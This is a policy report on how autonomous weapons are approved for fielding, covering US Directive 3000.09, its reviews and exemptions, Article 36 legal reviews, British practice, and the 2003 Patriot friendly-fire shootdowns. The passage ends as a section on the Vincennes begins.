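# Deciding Whether to Field an Autonomous Weapon: Software Reliability, Predictability, Doctrine and International Confidence

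## What is a fielding decision, and what makes it hard for autonomous weapons?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Some have existed for decades, mostly guns and interceptors that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles. Every new weapon needs a fielding decision, in which somebody judges whether it is ready for a state's forces to use in operations. A person firing a rifle picks the target each time and can catch a mistake at the last moment, but much of the checking for an autonomous weapon has to happen in advance, in the design, the tests and the instructions, perhaps years before anyone knows what the target will be.

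The most detailed public rules are in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a first version from 2012. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. No updated text appears to have been published by the start of December 2026, so this report uses the 2023 definitions. They bind only the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, notes that states have no agreed international definition.

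### Who picks the target

The American definitions depend on what the human does and very little on how advanced the machine is, so a crude device can be autonomous and a very sophisticated one semi-autonomous.

A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. For example, a missile that steers itself after launch is semi-autonomous, however elaborate its guidance, if the pilot picked out the enemy aircraft it was fired at.

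One kind of loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead, circles over an area, searches for certain types of radar signal and dives on a source that matches. It is autonomous because the operator chooses an area and a kind of target, but nobody chooses the particular radar it attacks. The Department of Defense makes the same distinction when it counts a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank, as a specific target group.

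A ship's close-in gun in automatic mode is autonomous too, even though a sailor watches over it, because it can fire at an incoming missile without waiting for approval of each engagement. *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (Hall, 2017), an article by an analyst on the US Joint Staff, gives the Phalanx gun on American warships as an example of an autonomous defence. Such a gun is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon if its operator can stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. That depends on the operator having enough time to act. An incoming missile may leave only seconds, and a stop button gives little supervision if the harm is done before the operator understands what is happening.

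(People often call these arrangements human "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" for supervised ones and "out of the loop" for the rest.)

The boundaries are less firm than the three examples suggest. Some homing missiles leave the launcher before their seekers have found a target. The Department still counts these as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. So the classification depends partly on how the crew fires the missile. If the crew's information about the target's location is out of date, the same missile could home in on something else.

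There is also disagreement about what counts as the "weapon". Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, considers the lack of an agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons" a critical gap and favours updating the existing definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, goes further and argues that the American definition should explicitly cover the software that combines sensor reports, assigns targets and directs a whole force of drones. If the Pentagon accepted that, a fielding decision could concern a software release that commands thousands of weapons. Claims about who has fielded what need some care, because even specialists use the terms loosely. *Defining Autonomy* says in one passage that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, though Russia has come closest, and in another that Russia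 is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine.

### Building, testing, fielding, using

Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, or placing it into such use, as opposed to tests, exercises or experiments. For the radar-hunting munition, fielding would come after design, formal development and testing. In large American programmes, formal development begins at a set point in the purchasing process called Milestone B, and in others after a preliminary design review. Testers would fly the munition on ranges, first with the developers and later under conditions meant to resemble combat. Senior officials would then make the required checks and decide whether to field it, meaning whether forces may have it for operations. Months later, a commander would make a separate decision about whether to launch one over a particular valley that night.

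A human still makes that last decision, even for a weapon with no operator in the loop. In a note on a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the American requirement for human judgement means a person must assess the setting and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously.

The commander knows the weather, where friendly troops are and whether there is a civil airport nearby, but cannot rerun the tests. The officials who approved the weapon have seen the tests but don't know the conditions of a particular launch. The operating envelope connects what the two know. It is the set of conditions of place, weather, targets and enemy action in which tests have shown the weapon to work and for which officials have approved it. If the envelope is vague, or if nobody has explained it to the commander,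 a sound fielding decision can still lead to a bad launch.

Under the American definition, a prototype counts as fielded once a unit has it for operational use, regardless of the programme's label or how the prototype was bought. This matters more now that the Pentagon wants to shorten the path from factory to front line. Its Project Agincourt, which began in September 2026, is meant to speed the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, an October letter about the project promised that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the department buys in quantity. Combat performance is probably the most realistic evidence of the three, but unlike the other two it can't be gathered before fielding. Someone therefore has to approve the first fifty drones without it, even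 if it later informs a decision to buy ten thousand.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

A statement that a weapon "works" can mean several things, and a weapon may have one of the relevant properties and lack the others.

Reliability is the probability that a system performs as required for a stated time or number of uses under stated conditions. If a ship's gun tracks and fires correctly in 995 of 1,000 trials against towed targets in calm seas, its estimated reliability under those conditions is 99.5%. The White House memorandum likewise ties reliability to "given conditions". The 99.5% figure is not evidence of robustness, the memorandum's separate term for maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including those outside the intended ones.

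Predictability is the degree to which people can foresee what a system will do in a given setting, and with what effects. For example, the gun is more predictable if its crew can say beforehand what it will do when two missiles and a friendly helicopter appear at once. The White House memorandum defines reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability but not predictability, which may matter most to a commander about to launch a weapon.

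Understandability concerns the person operating the weapon. Engineers with a simulator and a week to study it may be able to explain every shot the gun fires, but the sailor operating it has only a screen. If the screen does not make clear whether the gun is in automatic mode or which object it is about to engage, the gun is not understandable to the sailor.

A weapon that works as designed may still be unlawful to use in some settings. A munition that homes in on the heat of any running engine might do so every time, exactly as its makers promised, and give its operator a clear display. But in a town it could not tell an ambulance from an army truck, and the law of war requires attackers to distinguish between civilian and military objects. The same munition might be lawful against an armoured column in empty desert. A legal weapons review, the check a state makes before it adopts a weapon,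 therefore has to consider the expected uses as well as the device.

Reliability and predictability come apart most often when a weapon moves. Suppose the radar-hunting munition has found and struck the right emitter in 99 of 100 trials on a desert range, where the only radars were the ones the testers had put there. A navy then wants to use it along a busy coast, among merchant ships, a weather station and an airport, all of them transmitting. The 99% was a perfectly good measurement. It gives almost no help with the question of which signal the munition will dive on here, because the trials never presented it with a choice. (Why this happens, and how far testers can guard against it, needs a much longer answer.)

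A weapon can also be predictable and still be the wrong one to field. A gun that fires at everything approaching above a certain speed is predictable, but beside a civil flight path it should be left switched off because it would fire at civil aircraft.

### Hand-written rules, learned software and copied faults

In hand-written software, a programmer states the rule, for example that an object is a threat if it is closing faster than a set speed and its path will bring it within a set distance of the ship. Other people can read the rule, argue about it and trace a wrong engagement back to a line of code. Faults are usually slips, cases nobody thought of, or sensible rules that combine badly. With machine-learned software, engineers collect examples, such as many thousands of images labelled "tank" or "not a tank", and a training procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers until the outputs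 match the labels. No line in the result states what a tank is. The software may rely on something that accompanied tanks in the examples, such as churned mud, and nobody may notice until the weapon encounters a tank on a clean road. Engineers can rewrite a bad rule, but to fix a learned fault they typically add data and train again, which can alter behaviour elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service notes that changes machine learning makes to a system's operating state would require the system to be tested again. Many systems combine both kinds of software, and "hand-written" is becoming a loose term because AI tools also write code, though a reviewer can still read that code. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes Pentagon rules, in force since September 2026, under which code from an AI tool counts as unverified and a human must approve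 any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions.

The manufacturer installs the same software in every unit, so a software fault can make them all fail together. Suppose a force sends out 1,000 munitions on a mission and each has a 1% chance of failing. If the cause is a mechanical defect that strikes units independently, about ten will fail, and the chance of more than twenty failures is well under 1%. Now suppose the cause is a software fault triggered by a condition that arises on one mission in a hundred and affects all the munitions at once. On average, all 1,000 will fail on one mission in a hundred and none will fail on the other 99. Both cases average ten failures per mission, so a single reliability figure would hide the difference. An enemy who discovers the trigger could also produce the condition on purpose, making failures more frequent than one mission in a hundred. A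 correction can be copied to every unit too, but they all have the fault until it arrives. This is one reason the Department of Defense requires proof, before fielding, that engineers can reprogram a system quickly.

### What counts as a failure

The Department defines failure broadly, as an actual or perceived loss or degradation of intended function, or an inability to perform as intended or designed. Its list of causes includes human error, poor interaction between people and machines, malfunctions, degraded communications and coding errors. It also includes cyberattack, supply chain tampering, jamming, false signals, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. Much of the list dates back to the first version of the directive in 2012, when the Federation of American Scientists reported a similar list that included human error and coding errors.

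The wide definition makes it hard to give a single failure rate, because it covers both coding errors and enemy decoys. Engineers can look for a coding error in the software, but a decoy depends on what the enemy builds, and the enemy will change it after seeing what works. Hall, writing in 2017, thought that operators were finding it increasingly difficult to predict how a system would perform against an adversary who adapts. He added that machines are open to deception in ways people are not, since they lack the common sense and general frame of reference that a person would use to check faulty data. The software has improved a great deal since then, but so have the means of deceiving it, and a failure rate from a test range still depends on the testers' assumptions about the enemy.

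Failures also differ in how much harm they do. A munition that finds no target and drops into the sea has failed, but may have harmed nobody. The directive is meant above all to prevent unintended engagements, which are uses of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack, including unacceptable collateral damage. The Department asks for this risk to be reduced to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. It does not require zero risk, which a weapon could achieve only by never firing. The directive gives no number for "acceptable", and makes setting minimum thresholds for risk and reliability a research priority for an under secretary to oversee.

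### What the decision-maker has to answer

The person who signs therefore faces questions that no test report can settle alone.

- In which places, weather and kinds of fighting have tests shown the weapon to work, and how different are the places where commanders will want it?
- How often will it fail there, and how many of those failures would end in an attack on the wrong people or objects?
- Could one fault or one enemy trick affect every unit at once?
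- What would an enemy gain by causing an accident? Gallego (2026), a US senator, raised this in a letter to the Pentagon in June. If an accident could cost the United States its bases or overflight rights in another country, he argued, adversaries have a reason to manipulate hastily fielded systems into causing one. He also asked how the updated directive would prevent attacks on American troops by their own weapons.
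- Can an ordinary operator, tired and under fire, tell what the weapon is about to do and stop it in time?
- Do commanders know the limits of the operating envelope, and is the weapon lawful in the uses they are likely to make of it?
- Who will watch for changes after fielding, and how fast can they correct a fault or withdraw the weapon? The answer is not always at hand. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, and three did not know whether continuous monitoring would follow deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten is a small sample out of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage.
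- How much risk remains after all this, is the military need worth it, and who will answer for the choice?

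## Who approves an autonomous weapon, and what must they check?

US Directive 3000.09 requires three senior Pentagon officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless it belongs to one of four exempt categories. Other states publish much less about who decides and on what evidence. International law requires most of them to check that a new weapon is lawful, but each state judges its own weapons.

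### The version in force

The White House's deadline in NSPM-11 for an updated directive passed on 3 September 2026, and the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. The Pentagon could have issued a new one without releasing it. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex on sensitive matters.

The memorandum says little about what the update will change. It tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and also to test rigorously, so an official could cite it to support a shorter or a stricter approval procedure. The yearly review, which CSIS links to the pace of change in AI, differs more clearly from past practice. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) received a numbered change in May 2017, and the full replacement came only in January 2023. If the rules now change every year or two, a weapon that takes four years to develop could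 pass its first review under one version and undergo its second under another.

Congress may also turn some of the directive's testing rules into law. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, from June 2026, describes a draft Senate defence bill that would do this. The Pentagon would have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its safety testing. In July, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a panel had approved such rules. A statute would be harder to undo than a directive, which the Pentagon's leaders can rewrite themselves. Michael Horowitz, the former official who oversaw the 2023 rewrite, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the update because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He still thought Congress could usefully protect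 the human role in decisions to use force.

Public statements about the directive do not always match its text. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The 2023 text requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and does not contain the phrase "in the loop". The 2012 text did not contain it either, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which also corrected the common belief that the directive banned autonomous weapons. The directive has always allowed them, subject to approval.

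### Two reviews, with three signatures each

The military service or defence agency that wants the weapon sends a request to the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy. Before formal development, the Department of Defense requires unanimous approval from that under secretary, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer. It requires unanimous approval again before fielding, but the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, who oversees how the department buys and maintains equipment, replaces the research under secretary.

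An Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group helps the three signers. Its members represent the policy, acquisition and research offices, the department's lawyers, its AI office and parts of the Joint Staff. All must be government employees or serving members of the forces, so contractors cannot join. A service that is not sure whether its weapon needs a senior review can ask the group for advice. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who judges whether weapons work in realistic trials, also has a representative in the group but does not sign, so the three signers decide how much weight to give a bad test result.

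At the first review the weapon exists mostly on paper, so the officials look at its design and the plans for finishing it. They must verify that commanders and operators will be able to exercise judgement over the use of force. They must also verify that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intends, and will otherwise break off or ask the operator before continuing. The design and planned use must account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The officials also check the protections against failure and tampering, the test plans, the plans for following the department's AI principles, and a preliminary legal review.

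The list for the second review has no separate items for the limits on time and area or the risks to non-targets, so officials have to judge these through the test results and the final legal review. That seems a weakness, since trials often show that a designer's early assumptions about bystanders were wrong.

### Seven findings before fielding

At the second review, plans are no longer enough. The policy under secretary, the acquisition under secretary and the Vice Chairman must verify that:

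1. demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its controls, the doctrine and the training together allow people to exercise appropriate judgement and to follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement;
2. the service has put safety, anti-tamper and cybersecurity measures in place, and has a way of noticing changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could cause failures;
3. testers have assessed performance and reliability under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour;
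4. operators and commanders have adequate training and doctrine, and use them to understand what the weapon can and cannot do;
5. trained operators can readily understand the weapon, see its status, and switch its functions on and off;
6. any use of AI will be consistent with the department's ethical principles and its strategy for responsible AI;
7. lawyers have completed their review.

The officials judge the weapon together with its crew, so a gun with excellent test results should still fail the review if the navy has not yet written instructions for using it.

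The list contains no numbers. The evidence must be "consistent with the potential consequences" of an unintended engagement or of someone hijacking the weapon, so the standard rises with the harm a failure could do. For example, officials could accept fewer trials of a weapon meant for empty ocean than of one meant for a harbour. This standard is sensible, but two careful officials could disagree about whether the same test report was good enough.

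The condition about AI principles applies only to weapons that contain AI. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) quotes an official who pointed out that some autonomous weapons will not contain it, although AI would probably play a growing part. The principles require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Turning them into pass-or-fail tests is difficult, and there is some evidence that projects have not managed it. In a Government Accountability Office survey of ten military AI projects, officials on four said that their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI tenets, according to KJZZ. The audit's director described the tenets as a memo, without the force of a department instruction. The ten projects were not all weapons, and nothing suggests that they were all heading for a senior review. But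 an autonomous weapon that reaches the three signers with similar requirements ought to have trouble with the sixth finding.

### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

In the 2012 directive, testing, training and doctrine were meant to "ensure" that weapons would function as anticipated against an enemy who adapts. The 2023 version replaced "ensure" with "provide sufficient confidence".

The new wording can be read as a correction, because no set of trials can ensure that a complicated weapon will behave as intended in every battle, and any official who signed under the old wording was promising more than the evidence could support. It can also be read as a loosening, because the directive does not define "sufficient" and the people who want the weapon work in the same department as the people who decide. The right reading depends on how much confidence officials treat as enough, which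 the Pentagon has not said publicly.

At the time, the department played down the rewrite as a whole. Horowitz told reporters it was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon, according to the trade publication Breaking Defense. The text grew from 15 pages to 24, mainly because of the AI principles, a flowchart and the working group. Experts and supporters who spoke to Breaking Defense thought the additions made a confusing procedure easier to follow without placing major new limits on development. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a binding treaty, did not regard the new text as a substitute for one.

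### Weapons that skip the senior review

Four kinds of weapon do not need the three signatures:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode, such as a missile that homes in on an aircraft the pilot has chosen;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend a base with people in it, or a crewed ship or vehicle, against attacks that are very fast or that send in too many missiles or drones at once, provided that the targets are "materiel", roughly meaning equipment;
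- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations, again against materiel targets;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as a jammer that cuts a drone's radio link.

The exemption for defending uncrewed craft is looser than the one for crewed ships because it does not require the attack to be fast or overwhelming. A supervised gun on an uncrewed boat could therefore be exempt when the same gun on a destroyer would need a review. The directive gives no reason for the difference.

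An exempt weapon skips only the senior review. It still needs realistic testing, trained operators and a legal review. The service should record why the weapon qualifies for the exemption, both before formal development and before fielding. The directive does not apply to mines, cyber capabilities, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand. Other rules govern mines, even though a mine can kill without anyone choosing the victim.

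For exempt weapons, the ordinary approvals decide how soon troops get them. Many counter-drone guns probably belong here, since they shoot at equipment, defend bases or ships and have an operator watching. In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, signed a memorandum to speed up the approval of counter-drone systems, and in November he issued a corrected copy, as reported by Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. If tests point to low or manageable risk, approvers are to issue interim approvals while the longer paperwork continues. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The memorandum leaves the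 existing rules on operational use alone. (Whether this kind of speed is worth the risk is a separate question.)

### Changes that need a new approval

A modified version of an approved weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments or targets differ so much that they fall outside the earlier approval. The same applies if the service expects substantially different enemy countermeasures.

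The Department of Defense does not define "substantially", so it is unclear which changes require a review. Engineers change the algorithm every time they retrain learned software on new images, and few people would want three of the Pentagon's most senior officials to meet each time. But a weapon could become one that nobody approved through fifty changes that were each too small to trigger a review.

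A less demanding rule covers the smaller changes. After the first operational trials, the service must test further changes to check that they have not degraded critical safety features. Testers must also look for new "operating states", such as a mode in which the weapon tracks two kinds of target at once, and examine how the weapon behaves in them. The service must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings, which may require more testing even if the software stays the same.

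The government can review a software change only if it knows about it. The White House memorandum orders agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that forces depend on unless the government knows and approves. Without this rule, a supplier's routine update could take a weapon outside its approved limits before anyone asked for a review.

### A ship's gun goes through the procedure

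Suppose a navy develops a gun that shoots down missiles and drones. In automatic mode, it picks its own targets while a sailor watches and can stop it. It defends a crewed ship against attacks that leave only seconds to respond, and its targets are equipment, so it is exempt from review by the three officials. The navy records why the gun is exempt, tests it, has lawyers review it, trains the crews and fields it.

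Two years later, small boats packed with explosives start attacking ships. Engineers give the gun a camera and machine-learning software that recognises types of boat, and the navy wants it to find and sink hostile boats on its own. Whether the gun is still exempt depends on how the navy plans to use it. If it will fire only at uncrewed boats racing towards the ship in a swarm, and the sailor can still stop it, the navy can fairly argue that the exemption covers boats as well as missiles.

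That argument fails if the gun will watch a stretch of sea and sink any boat that matches a description, whether or not the boat is attacking, because this is no longer defence against a fast or overwhelming attack. A crewed boat is a harder case, because the directive relies on a general Pentagon dictionary to define "materiel" and does not specify whether a boat with people aboard counts as equipment.

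Say the navy wants the version that watches the sea. The original gun never had a senior review, so the navy can't avoid the reviews by arguing that the new version is only a small change to a weapon that had already passed one. At the first review, officials would ask what limits where and when the gun can engage targets. It might engage only within three kilometres of the ship, for example, and only for twenty minutes after a sailor activates it. They would also ask how the gun would respond to a fishing boat that turns towards the ship because its crew haven't noticed the warship.

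By the second review, the officials would want to see trials with boats like that. If the trials took place in open water and the gun did not fire on any fishing boat, the officials might reasonably approve it for open water. If the fleet later wanted to take it into a narrow strait full of ferries, smugglers and coastguard launches, the navy would probably need both reviews again, because the environment would be substantially different from the one the officials had approved.

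Suppose instead that a commander in the strait has only the original gun and wants to use its automatic mode against boats in the same way. The new use would also need senior review and approval, even if the gun is unmodified, because American regional commanders must make sure that their forces do not use or modify an exempt weapon in ways the exemption doesn't cover.

### The waiver for urgent need

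In cases of "urgent military need", any of the three under secretaries or the Vice Chairman may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The clause does not define urgency, set an end date, or require anyone to review the decision afterwards or tell Congress.

The waiver covers only the approvals and the lists of things that the officials must verify. Other parts of the directive, which the waiver does not mention, also require realistic testing, certification that operators have been trained, and a legal review. If the navy got a waiver for its boat-hunting gun, it would still have to do all that work, but senior officials outside the navy would not check whether the work was good enough, at a time when the navy would be in a hurry.

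Outsiders can't tell how often this happens. Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review or would do so, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). There are good reasons to keep a new weapon's limits secret from an enemy, but without even a count of approvals, refusals and waivers, outsiders can't judge whether the procedure is strict in practice.

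### Legal reviews under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, also requires a legal review. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The protocol binds more than 170 states, including the United Kingdom, China and Russia, but not the United States or Israel. The United States has required legal reviews under its own policy since 1974. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that every state needs to carry them out, since no state may use an unlawful weapon.

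Article 36 does not prescribe a method for reviewing weapons. A state can assign the review to one military lawyer or to a large committee, and it does not have to publish the result. No international body checks the reviews, and only a minority of states are known to have a regular procedure for them.

A legal reviewer normally asks whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether users can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. For a rifle, the reviewer can answer these questions mostly by examining the rifle and its ammunition, because a soldier will decide whom to shoot. An autonomous weapon makes part of that decision itself, so the reviewer needs to know how often it mistakes a civilian object for a military one, and under what conditions.

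For the boat-hunting gun, a report that it recognised 98% of boats correctly in open water would tell a lawyer little about the strait. The lawyer would need to know which boats made up the other 2%. If the gun sometimes ignored an attack boat, the navy would have a military problem. If it sometimes took a ferry for an attack boat, the navy would have a legal one, and a worse one where ferries are common. Trials in the intended setting, or in a close imitation of it, are the only good source for this. (How testers produce such evidence, and what they can miss, is a large subject of its own.)

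A lawyer might conclude that the gun is lawful only outside shipping lanes. That conclusion is useful only if the captain receives the condition in a form he or she can apply. A legal opinion can also stop being valid when the software or the place of use changes.

Under Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum, lawyers should finish reviewing counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the information they need, ExecutiveGov reports. That may be enough time to apply well-understood law to a good test report, but it is too short to organise new sea trials if the report contains too little evidence.

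### Britain and other states

In the United Kingdom, Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), applies to AI throughout the Ministry of Defence, from software that predicts when a lorry needs repair to software that recognises targets. It puts into practice five ethical principles that the ministry announced in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, reduction of bias and harm, and reliability. Each main part of the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee this. Military lawyers at the ministry's doctrine centre in Shrivenham carry out Article 36 reviews separately.

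The American directive is based on what a weapon does without its operator, whether or not it contains AI. The British approach has the advantage of covering software that fires nothing but strongly influences the people who do, such as a program that ranks targets for a human to approve. The American directive makes it much clearer which three people must approve an autonomous weapon. The British government has also said it opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase that leaves about as much to judgement as the American "appropriate levels".

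In papers for the United Nations talks in 2018 and 2019, Australia described its legal review as one part of a longer "system of control" that runs from design and testing through training to the orders for a particular operation. Sweden has had a standing body for legal reviews since 1974. Neither country has published anything as specific about autonomous weapons as the seven American findings.

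China and Russia have to carry out Article 36 reviews, but neither appears to have published a procedure showing who approves an autonomous weapon, what evidence that person must see or which changes require a new decision. Israel, which the protocol does not bind, has said that it reviews the legality of new weapons but publishes little about how. Any of the three may have careful internal rules, but other governments cannot read them to check.

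## What went wrong with automated weapons already in service?

The best-documented accidents with automated weapons involve air defences, which have used computers to track and classify targets for decades. When an air defence system destroys a friendly aircraft or an airliner, the government responsible usually holds an inquiry and publishes at least part of it. In most of these accidents, a computer helped identify the target and a person decided to fire, so the engagements were not strictly autonomous. They are still relevant because a fully automatic system would rely on much the same sensors and software, without a person to catch mistakes.

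It is unclear how often people catch a weapon's mistakes. In several of the accidents below, a person approved a shot that he or she should have refused. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argues that a human who must authorise each engagement is a natural fail-safe, because he or she can halt a failing weapon before it does more damage. An autonomous weapon might go on attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition.

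### The British Tornado, 2003

The Patriot is an American ground-based system of radars, computers and launchers that can shoot down aircraft and ballistic missiles. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the job of Patriot units was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles, and they had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals.

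In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As it began to descend, a Patriot battery watching for ballistic missiles detected it. Patriot's computer classified objects by their flight path and other features, including whether they answered an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a radio query to which friendly aircraft reply with a code. The Tornado did not reply. The battery crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, apparently coming straight at them.

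The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They launched, and the missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and the navigator.

The RAF's Board of Inquiry found that the Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists the eight contributory factors the Board identified. The factor most closely related to the software was the criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile. These were very broad because they were based on the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards its own airfield met them. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

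The computer worked as programmed, but the specification was wrong. Verification, which tests whether software meets its specification, would probably have found no fault. Only validation, which would have tested whether the software suited airspace full of coalition aircraft, could have exposed the mistake.

Problems with both the Tornado and the Patriot battery contributed to the missing IFF reply. The Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and certain power failures did not set off a warning in the cockpit. The ground crew had checked the encrypted code, Mode 4, before the engines started, and it worked, but the Board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, as a second means of identification, but the Patriot battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The lack of a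 reply counted as evidence that the aircraft was an enemy. The Board was confident that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shootdown.

The crew also knew less than they should have about what else was flying. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working largely on its own, not that the weapon chose its targets. The Board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

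The army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given the crew that shot down the Tornado little preparation for false alarms. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed. That is easier to see now than it was for the crew at the time. If the object had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have killed them.

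The remaining factors lay outside the battery. The people who planned the return routes had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries. The Tornado's crew did not follow the procedure for aircraft with failed IFF because they didn't know theirs had failed. Caplin (2004), the junior minister who reported the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame. That seems right, though such a finding can leave nobody feeling obliged to fix anything. The Board at least made specific recommendations, and its reviewing officer added two cheap and sensible ones, which were to check every aircraft's IFF after take-off and to make sure that the cockpit warning covers every way the equipment can fail.

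### The American F/A-18, eleven days later

On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* noted that his death prompted investigative reporting by the Boston Globe. This time the system classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. That mistake is stranger than the one over Kuwait, because a jet in level flight and a ballistic missile follow very different paths.

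There is also less public evidence. The Defense Science Board covered both shootdowns, but its full report is classified, and the public summary gives little detail about either one and warns that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. *Army of None*, a 2018 book by the same analyst who described the human fail-safe, gives a fuller account. Patriot radars had been displaying false ballistic missile tracks. An officer ordered the launchers from standby to ready, without meaning for anyone to fire yet, but the battery was in automatic mode, so the system launched as soon as it could. If that account is correct, the F/A-18 shootdown is the clearest case of the weapon completing an engagement that nobody had decided on.

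In a third incident, which killed no aircrew, a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked another American fighter. The pilot took the battery for an enemy missile site and bombed a radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

### What the Defense Science Board blamed

The panel identified three general weaknesses, none of which resembled the 1991 Patriot clock fault, a plain software error.

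The first was Mode 4 IFF, which "performed very poorly". The panel said this should have surprised nobody, since the same trouble had appeared in many training exercises, and it was puzzled that the problem had never received enough support for a lasting fix. This may be the most uncomfortable finding for a fielding decision, because the exercises had revealed the fault and the forces still went to war with it.

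The panel also found that Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and warships did not share the common picture that commanders assumed they had. The communication links, and the ability to match one sensor's tracks with another's, were "simply not there", so a battery could be very much on its own.

The third weakness was the way crews operated Patriot. The system worked largely automatically, and its operators had learned to trust it. That design makes sense against heavy missile attacks, when nobody has time to examine each track. In the Iraq war, though, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles over thirty days, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The panel put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to one.

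Suppose the software correctly recognised every ballistic missile and mistook a friendly aircraft for a threat on only one sortie in 10,000. Most people would call that excellent. But 41,000 sorties would produce about four false alarms beside nine real ones, so when the alarm sounded, the chance that the target was friendly would be nearly one in three. In a war with 900 missiles and the same number of sorties, it would be less than one in 200. The software would be equally good in both wars, and a crew who trusted it completely would be making a reasonable bet in one and a terrible bet in the other. (The one in 10,000 is invented; nobody has published the real figure.)

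The panel recommended giving operators more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. It still judged Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success". Eight of the nine engagements were confirmed successes and the ninth was a probable one, and none of the missiles engaged caused damage or casualties. The automatic operation that the panel criticised probably contributed to that success.

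### The *Vincennes*, 1988

In the Patriot shootdowns, the computer gave the crew wrong information. Fifteen years earlier, the crew of an American cruiser misread data that was mostly correct.

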